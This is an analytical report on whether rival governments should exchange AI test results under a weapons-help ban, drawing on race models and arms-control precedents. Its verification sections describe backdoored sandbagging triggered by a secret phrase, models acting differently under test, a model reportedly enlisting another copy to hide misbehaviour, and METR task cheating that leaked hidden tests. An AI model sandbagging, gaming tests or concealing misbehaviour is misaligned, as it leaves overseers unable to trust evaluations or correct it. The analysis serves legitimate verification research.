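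A fix that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In this case the danger was smaller, since Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If the weakness were more serious, a government that shared its details with a rival after such a fix would still be giving away information the rival could use.

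O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can prepare in time only if adversaries either don't know about a dangerous ability or have no access to a model that has it. Their argument also applies to safeguard weaknesses. Once a rival is told about a weakness, safety depends entirely on whether it can access the model. Details of an unrepaired weakness are therefore less dangerous to share before a model's release, when outsiders can't use it, than afterwards. Scores are more sensitive before release, because that is when a rival learns most from them. A single rule about when to share a test report therefore wouldn't suit both parts.

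"Fix first" also distorts what the rival sees. If testers find ten weaknesses and the developer repairs eight, the rival receives a report on only those eight. The other two matter most for compliance, because they still let users obtain forbidden help. Anthropic's scale allows a higher severity rating for a weakness with no near-term repair, so the most serious problems could remain secret longest. Software researchers traditionally dealt with slow repairs by setting a deadline of a few months, after which they could publish. Two rival governments are unlikely to accept a deadline that forces them to reveal a working route to weapons help.

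They would also have a reason to avoid finding weaknesses. Legal scholars have warned that developers may avoid recording risks because the record could help someone sue them. Under a ban, a state that reported an unrepaired weakness might be documenting its own breach. The Fable 5 suspension adds to this worry, because two models were offline for more than two weeks over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, even though the government involved was Anthropic's own.

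### What a checker loses without the details

UK AISI has found general weaknesses in every system it tested, so a checker would already assume that any given model has one. If a government says only that it tested a model's safeguards, the checker can't tell whether finding the weakness took ten minutes or seven hours, whether the testers covered hacking as well as biology, or whether anyone tested the fix. The government could truthfully say the same about a model whose safeguards held for five hours on biology and ten minutes on everything else.

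The missing details matter because the strongest models may well have the forbidden abilities. If a publicly released model has them and its weights are private, compliance depends on whether its safeguards keep users from reaching them. A model that scores high with its safeguards off can still comply if the safeguards are strong, but the checker can't judge their strength from a statement that testing took place.

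GAO's report discloses more than that bare statement, but not everything. It gives the time limit, the attack scenarios and the result, which are enough to show that the problem is widespread. Readers can't tell whether a particular company complies, because the detailed findings don't identify the platforms. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare platforms.

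The sample text in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard gives the testers' hours but not their methods. Adding the topics covered, the testers' level of access and the results of a retest after repairs would restore much of the information the checker needs. Reporting the hours carries some risk, because attackers could use a low figure to choose which model to try. States would also be more willing to report seven hours than ten minutes, so if an agreement made these figures optional, a checker would have reason to suspect that a state that withheld them had a figure of about ten minutes.

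## How knowing a rival's results changes a national AI effort

A rival's test report goes first to analysts, who compare it with their own country's results and estimate the gap. Officials then decide whether to act. They might push their developers to go faster, direct research towards what the rival has shown to be possible, or send spies after a particular model or tool. They might also conclude that they are safely ahead, or too far behind to catch up.

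### The leading state

A government that is ahead mainly wants to know how much time it has. Suppose it believes its rival is six months behind, give or take four, and its developers want two extra months of safety testing before a release. The country would lose its lead during the delay if the rival is less than two months behind, and on these figures the chance of that is about 16%.

Suppose the rival shares a hacking score that leaves the estimate at six months but narrows the margin to 1.7, as in the earlier worked example. The delay becomes much safer, because the chance of losing the lead drops to about 1%. If the score is instead better than expected and the estimate falls to 2.4 months, the chance rises to about 41%, and the government has a strong reason to refuse the delay.

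The leader usually learns less about research, because it has already done most of what the rival's report describes, but it may learn what to protect. For example, if the rival is close in hacking but far behind in biology, the leader's biology training material is worth guarding more carefully.

### The trailing state

A trailing state also learns what is possible. This can change its research even if the rival's results don't reveal its methods, because much of the risk in a research project is that the goal can't be reached. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that gives it a 20% chance of success expects a return of $6 million, so it doesn't start. If a rival's result raises the chance to 60%, the expected return is $18 million and the project goes ahead. The chance stays below 100% because the rival may have succeeded with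 chips or data that the laboratory lacks.

A published result can also show a rival which research to pursue. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that some of the model's hacking ability came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory that wants the same ability can put its computing power into a stronger general model instead of a specialised hacking programme.

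Test results can also guide espionage. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to work cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A spy agency that sees a model's scores with and without a private scaffold, as in the invented hacking report, knows whether the scaffold is worth stealing. Such software is far smaller than a model's weights.

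A government that finds it is far behind could give up the race or gamble on catching up, and theory doesn't settle which. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results from an AI race game that point towards gambling, though the players were individuals, not governments.

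### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes the best-known formal argument that knowing a rival's results is dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins.

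The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. For two teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

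- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own:** s = µ / 2e
- **Each team knows only its own capability:** s = x / (1 + e)
- **Both teams know both capabilities:** the leader chooses s = lead / e

An exchange of honest test results would move two states from the second situation towards the third. In the third, the weaker team can drop its precautions to catch up, so the leader has to cut its own safety until catching up is no longer worthwhile. With maximum enmity, the weaker team will drop all its precautions, and the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead.

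Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.5 in a race where µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.2, its lead is 0.3, so it lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.3, its lead is 1.2, so it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero. For this leader, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk whenever the lead is more than 0.75.

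Whether information is dangerous on average depends on how often two teams are close. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for four cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
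| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first two rows, the risk rises with each increase in what teams know, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so a reckless winner is rare. When everyone's capability is public, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams.

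The third row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also note. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with haste, openness is safer than secrecy. With five teams, competition makes the race so dangerous that knowing the others' capabilities hardly matters.

### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If two states' scores differ by d, the leader wins with probability

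1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues built. At maximum enmity, the payoffs imply that two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/m, up to 1. The table uses both formulas.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a 0.3-point lead in score wins | Disaster risk when two states know they are equal |
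|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 86% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99% | 90% |

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners won't help, but those that are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example (µ = 1.44, enmity = 0.9), disclosure makes the race safer when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

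The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness, meaning how much difference extra work makes. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much an extra year of work would achieve, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what building a bomb would take. Secrecy and spending rose, and safety received relatively less attention.

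It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast, certain progress probably also believe the race is decisive. In 2023, they cited excitement about language models as possible hype, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those estimates implied, as the UK AISI series on hacking tasks illustrates. By their reasoning, leaders who have watched that progress are more likely to treat a small lead as decisive, which makes disclosure riskier now than it seemed in 2023.

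### Which assumptions real competition strains

Both basic models assume the race has one winner. In practice, developers release a new AI system every few months and both countries use their own, so a lead in one generation may not decide the race, which makes openness safer. But when Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology cause a disaster too, the danger rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

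The public version of each model also assumes that both states know the exact lead. Real estimates are much rougher, and a single weapons-uplift score would leave the two states somewhere between the private and public cases.

How many precautions the leader keeps depends on how its lead compares with the time it would save by dropping them. If dropping every precaution would bring a release forward by four months, a leader six months ahead could keep them all, even with maximum enmity toward its rival, and telling both sides the true gap would calm the race. If dropping them would save 12 months, the same leader would keep only half. No one has measured this saving for a national AI effort, and some precautions, such as filters added after training, may add little delay.

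Both models also treat capability as fixed, so information can affect only a state's choices. If shared elicitation methods narrow the gap between rivals, they create the close race in which disclosure is most dangerous in both models. The disaster in both models is an accident that hurts everyone equally, while a ban on AI help with weapons is mainly meant to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

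The published cyber results for Mythos Preview offer a rare look at how people in a trailing country react. ChinaTalk found that few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Cyber Zen Heart, a technology commentary account, said that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was.

Others worried about what China would miss. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, argued that if companies stopped selling their best models to the public, weaker laboratories could no longer distil them or even find out how they solve problems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given a group of mostly American companies access to Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC noted that China's banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software but would have to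 find the flaws themselves.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, gave the clearest example of treating a rival's result as a research goal. OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reported that he called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must build an equivalent. His company would benefit if Beijing agreed. 360 also claimed to have found about 1,000 previously unknown software flaws with AI, and OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* compared that scale with Anthropic's. The work may have been under way before Mythos was announced, so it isn't evidence that the announcement changed 360's plans.

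At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access to the model and was refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The request shows that a trailing state may seek access to a rival's model after seeing an impressive score, but the claim that Beijing approved it comes only from the rival government.

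*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that by August, Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American developers, but it was drafting possible sanctions as a response to American measures against Chinese companies. Officials had also discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of their own models, and a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed releasing future models in tiers based on their power and risk.

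None of these accounts identifies a Chinese programme that started, sped up or changed direction because of the results. The reactions also can't be attributed to the results alone, because Anthropic announced a score, an account of flaws in real software and a decision to exclude China at the same time. China probably keeps its research plans more secret than its diplomatic complaints, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

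The link to decisions is clearer for countries outside the rivalry. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that within two weeks of the announcement, Singapore's financial regulator was urging banks to fix weaknesses and South Korean agencies had met to discuss their response. Banks can act on a warning about their software without knowing which country is ahead in AI.

### American reactions to Chinese results

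American officials have mostly used the results for Chinese models as proof that the United States is winning. When CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and credited Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI's results could also be a reason for worry. In November 2025, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the country's frontier.

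The administration hasn't become more willing to slow down since CAISI estimated an eight-month lead in May. In late July, Trump said he didn't want restrictions under which "all of a sudden, we come in second to China", and a White House spokesperson said the administration was "doubling down on innovation" to widen the gap, according to The Business Times. Neither remark was a response to CAISI's figures, so they show only that the fear of losing persisted after the estimate.

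Stronger Chinese results have brought threats. After Moonshot released a model that was said to rival some of the best American ones, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that had stolen intellectual property. His stated reason was theft, though a weak model would probably have drawn less attention. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks at the September summit, but that plan is similarly hard to trace to any test.

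There are also signs that the government doesn't treat CAISI as central to its decisions. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Democrats on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no permanent leader. Its last one, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job four days after starting. The letter comes from the opposition party, but an office without stable leadership is poorly placed to get its test results used in decisions about the pace of the national AI effort.

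### The case that disclosure calms a race

Governments that can't see a rival's progress often assume the worst. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him to illustrate how uncertainty drives a race. Their most detailed example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

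The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that its fear had been exaggerated. This casts doubt on Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument that credible information from Moscow might have prevented this race. A correction may come too late to stop a programme that already has factories, budgets and supporters.

In their other cases, knowing a rival's progress sometimes encourages racing and sometimes discourages it. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everybody could see what it had achieved. The United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret through the 1980s, and no rival raced to match it. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not raced to do so, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to everyone knowing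 how far ahead the existing nuclear powers are. These cases fit the model, but they aren't an independent test of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact avoids a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes, so rivals also need a rough idea of that gap to strike a bargain.

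*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to war. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before such AI exists, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage disagrees about speed, because he thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

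Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government might attack a rival's AI programme out of fear that it will soon make a disarming first strike possible, even if no such strike is feasible. A credible hacking score showing that the rival's model is far weaker than feared could remove a reason to attack, but a high score would supply one. A state that shares its results honestly can't choose which kind of score its rival sees.

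Disclosing test results is most likely to calm the AI race between the United States and China when the gap between their models is wide and at least one side has misjudged it. A result that shows a smaller gap than either government expected would give them a reason to speed up.

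## What verification needs from the results

A government that hands over test results risks speeding up its rival, so it will want good evidence in return that the rival is complying with the ban. At most, a result can show that a particular model, under rigorous testing, gives less weapons help than an agreed limit. It can't show that the state has no other model, or that this one will stay under the limit after further training.

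Chance is the easiest source of error to handle. In the invented agreement, no state may release a model that can take over more than 20 of 100 simulated networks. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would take over 14 or fewer about 8% of the time, and 13 or fewer about 5% of the time. To keep the risk of passing a model at the limit to 5% or less, the two states would accept 13 takeovers and reject 14. With 1,000 networks, they could accept a rate of up to nearly 18%. More testing reduces this error, but it doesn't correct for testers using the wrong method or the wrong model.

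### How a low score can mislead

The testers may not have tried hard to get a high score. Models can complete longer hacking tasks when they get more tokens. A state that wants a low score can therefore publish only true numbers but test with a small token budget and leave the budget out of its report.

The testers may also have used a different version of the model from the one that matters. Developers keep several versions of a model, including some without the usual safeguards. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one (METR, 2026). It used both through an API, a connection that lets a tester send questions to a model running on the developer's computers. The tester sees the answers but can't see which weights produced them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI gave METR a different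 model from the one it claimed, but a government testing a rival's model this way would have to consider whether the rival had done so.

The model may underperform on purpose. A state could train it to answer weapons questions badly unless the user types a secret phrase. A model might also hold back without anyone planning it, if training has taught it to behave differently in tests. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol held back, but it observed the model reasoning about the test environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

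METR could look for such signs because OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning. METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks a conventional pre-release test can't settle that question, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer is very unlikely to give a rival government such access.

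Finally, the state may have another model, such as one that a military agency trained in secret. Even a flawless, fully detailed test report on the declared model would reveal nothing about it.

### Three scores for one model

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a score can depend on one decision about method. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

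GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for grading its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

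| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose an agreement limited models to a time horizon of 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule, since even the top of the interval is below the limit, but it would fail under either of the other rules. A government that received only the figure of 11.3 hours, without the scoring rule, would not know that the result was open to dispute. It would also misjudge how the model compares with its competitors. Transformer puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

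None of the three rules suits every purpose. A company that wants to know whether a model can do honest programming work should count cheating as failure. When the goal is to verify a ban on hacking help, though, that rule would lower a model's score for showing the skill the ban is about, because breaking into the test environment is itself a hack. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

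METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but based this partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. To interpret a score, a checker would therefore need the scoring rule, the prompts, the task wording and enough transcripts to see what the testers counted as cheating.

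METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A laboratory testing a Chinese model in Beijing would presumably be at least as restricted in what it could tell Washington.

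### How much detail reduces suspicion

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a checker's mind. If a state reports a pass, the probability that it is cheating becomes

P(cheating | pass) = P(pass | cheating) × P(cheating) / P(pass)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. Suppose also that a compliant state passes 95% of the time, and that the test report is so vague that a cheater could pass 60% of the time by testing gently or picking a convenient scoring rule. In 1,000 such cases, 180 of the 300 cheaters and 665 of the 700 compliant states would pass. Since 180 of the 845 passes come from cheaters, a pass lowers the government's estimate from 30% to about 21%.

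If the report documents the test fully and a cheater can pass only 10% of the time, 30 of the 695 passes come from cheaters, and the suspicion falls to about 4%. The table repeats the calculation for governments with higher or lower initial suspicion, and for a bare "pass" with no report, which a cheater could always announce.

| Suspicion before the test | After a bare "pass" | After a pass with a vague report | After a pass with a full report |
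|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 30% | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| 50% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The bare "pass" raises suspicion very slightly, because a few compliant states would honestly report a failure and a cheater never would.

The result in these examples depends on how often a cheater can pass, which nobody has measured. Information that makes each trick harder would lower that rate, such as elicitation details, transcripts and results with safeguards off. A competitor wants most of the same information. Sharing only the safe parts of a report would leave a cheater's chance of passing nearly as high as before.

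Several vague reports are a poor substitute for one full report because the passes they describe aren't independent evidence. A state that gets one pass by testing at a small token budget can get the next four the same way. If the passes were independent, five with vague reports would reduce suspicion about as much as one with a full report.

Even a full report can lower suspicion only so far if some cheaters would use a hidden model. Those cheaters would pass every time, because the model they declare really does comply. If a third of cheaters did this and the report caught all the others, a pass would still leave about a 13% chance that the state is cheating. Lowering that to 4% would also require finding out what other models the state has.

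Detailed results also protect compliant states. If a compliant state reports on 20 models a year and each has a 5% chance of failing the test, the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. Under the vague test, one failure would raise the other side's suspicion from 30% to about 77%. The accused state could dispel that suspicion only by showing what went wrong, which means releasing the details it had hoped to keep secret.

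How much suspicion can remain is a political question. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that no treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s the United States considered verification adequate if it could be highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration later set a stricter standard because it thought the Soviet Union might break rules even for no military advantage.

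A government's initial suspicion also depends on politics. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 contained no verification provisions, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. A government that starts with a 2% suspicion can accept vague reports. The United States is unlikely to start that low with China, because it accuses Chinese companies of copying its models on a large scale. The "in time to respond" standard is also harder to meet for AI, because a state can copy a finished model in hours, whereas building missiles takes years.

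### Why arms control is rare

States have often wanted evidence about each other's weapons but feared revealing their own. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is a main reason so few agreements exist. Arming is expensive ($2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016), and rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, a state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but it often refuses because inspectors good enough to catch cheating would also see things that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.

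Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. In a "closed deal" the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open deal" the other state cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors or handing over data. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the state that might arm will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects it. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. G is what the state gains from the new weapon, compared with what it would get if caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is a cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain.

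With λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 8 and k = 0.1, the inequality holds only if τ is at least 0.67, so the watcher must catch a secret programme at least 67% of the time. If G, the value of the weapon, is only 4, catching it 22% of the time is enough. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises when a state can arm quickly, which makes an agreement about software harder.

The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, beyond which the watcher learns so much that it would do better to break the deal and use the information. If the watcher needs a detection rate of 67% but any access that gives more than 50% reveals too much, no deal can work. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing else of value, however tempting it is to cheat.

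The two requirements conflict more when the forbidden item is small, quick to make and similar to something civilian, or when it is kept near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman, for example, expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. An AI model is an extreme case because the same weights hold the abilities to help with a pathogen and to write software, so nearly anything that reveals one ability reveals something about the other.

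Washington can already test China's published models without China's permission, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms is enough for a closed deal about them. Beijing can't do the same with the strongest American models, so it would need an open deal. The positions were reversed during the Cold War, when the United States was the more open society and pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted.

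Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and everyone could see them under construction. Nobody could reliably tell a civilian aircraft industry from a military one without inspectors, and Britain didn't want inspectors because they would discover how few supplies its forces had. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

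Iraq, the most painful case, had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors who searched it would have learned how to reach him. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

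A government can misread a refusal to be inspected if it underestimates how often innocent states refuse. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is cheating, that cheaters always refuse full inspection, and that innocent states refuse one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises its suspicion to 81%. If an innocent state with other secrets to guard would actually refuse nine times in ten, the refusal should raise its suspicion to only 32%. A Chinese or American refusal to hand over transcripts of a hacking test would be similarly ambiguous, since either government has commercial and military reasons to refuse.

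Negotiators have reached deals by making the monitoring less revealing. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections that protected other military secrets.

These cases support the argument but don't show how much of the world's arming it explains. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries, but fear of exposure may have caused only part of that. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks get their way because the monitoring that would satisfy them would reveal too much. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty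 from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Missile test data under START I

The closest precedent for exchanging AI test results is the exchange of missile test data. During a test flight, a missile radios back measurements, called telemetry, such as its acceleration, its temperatures and the times its stages separate. The country that built the missile uses telemetry to learn how well the missile works, and anyone else who receives the signal and knows how to read it can do the same.

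The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned each side from hiding telemetry if that would impede verification, but didn't specify which data the other side needed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the country running the test therefore decided for itself what it could encrypt.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, removed that choice. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) describes how the treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads and capped the total throw-weight of its deployed missiles, roughly the weight they can carry towards a target, at 3,600 tons. The treaty also counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner had tested it. Only flight tests could show a missile's throw-weight or the number of warheads it had been tested with, so the treaty's limits on weapons depended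 on its telemetry rule.

Each side had to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made in flight, without encryption, jamming or a narrow radio beam that the other side couldn't pick up. It then had to hand over recordings. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets out the original procedure in detail:

- The recordings were due within 50 days, with a summary of each tape and an explanation of any gaps.
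- The tester also supplied "interpretive data", such as how the signal was organised and how to convert its numbers into physical quantities.
- It supplied an acceleration profile for every stage of the missile, from engineering estimates if it had taken no suitable measurements.
- It had to demonstrate the playback equipment and let the other side buy it.
- The recipient had 45 days to complain about a bad tape, and the tester had 30 days to explain or replace it.

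The negotiators understood that no one can interpret a recording without knowing the method behind it. A reader needs the conversion factors to interpret a tape, just as they need the scoring rule to interpret METR's figure of 11.3 hours.

The treaty also let each side keep some things secret. Neither had to provide interpretive data for signals from the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. On up to two tests a year of one existing type of missile, a country could encrypt data about the missile's front section after it had separated. It could never encrypt data about the stages, because that data revealed throw-weight. The line between open and secret data followed the treaty's limits. An AI agreement could try to draw a similar line, but would have trouble because a hacking score is harder to separate from the prompts behind it than stage data is from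 warhead data.

The recipient could also check the tapes. American stations could pick up much of the broadcast themselves. No signal gets through during the fiery part of re-entry, and the protocol required each side to transmit some measurements by radio before and after it so that the other side could judge whether the recording was authentic. A laboratory that tests an AI model sends no signal that a foreign listener can compare with its report.

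Each side learned more from START's missile telemetry than it needed to verify compliance. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the verification value of information from its intelligence value, and the telemetry had a lot of both. It gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have prevented worst-case guesses about them.

### The narrower exchange under New START

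By the time START I expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia disagreed about whether to keep exchanging missile telemetry. The United States initially wanted an unlimited exchange, according to Semenov, who drew on leaked American diplomatic cables. Russia objected that the obligation was unequal because it was developing new missiles and would keep broadcasting new information, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported at the time that the dispute helped delay the replacement treaty.

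Russia also worried about American missile defence. Detailed data on how a missile accelerates and releases its warheads would help anyone building a system to shoot it down. Semenov considers the final arrangement acceptable partly because a few exchanges would not provide enough data to build such a system.

The United States also wanted to protect its own secrets. When the US Senate (2010) approved New START, it required the president to certify that the treaty would never require the country to share telemetry from missile-defence interceptors or from the target missiles used to test them. Before sharing telemetry from long-range missiles with conventional warheads, the president had to certify that doing so would not make the weapon less effective. The data also had to show that the weapon fell outside the treaty's limits, unless Russia gave significant data about a newer system in return.

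Negotiators could compromise on telemetry because the new treaty no longer depended on it. The treaty did not limit throw-weight or use flight tests to count warheads. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, states that none of the treaty's obligations required the data. Semenov thinks the telemetry exchange survived because of American domestic politics, since the Senate valued it for building confidence.

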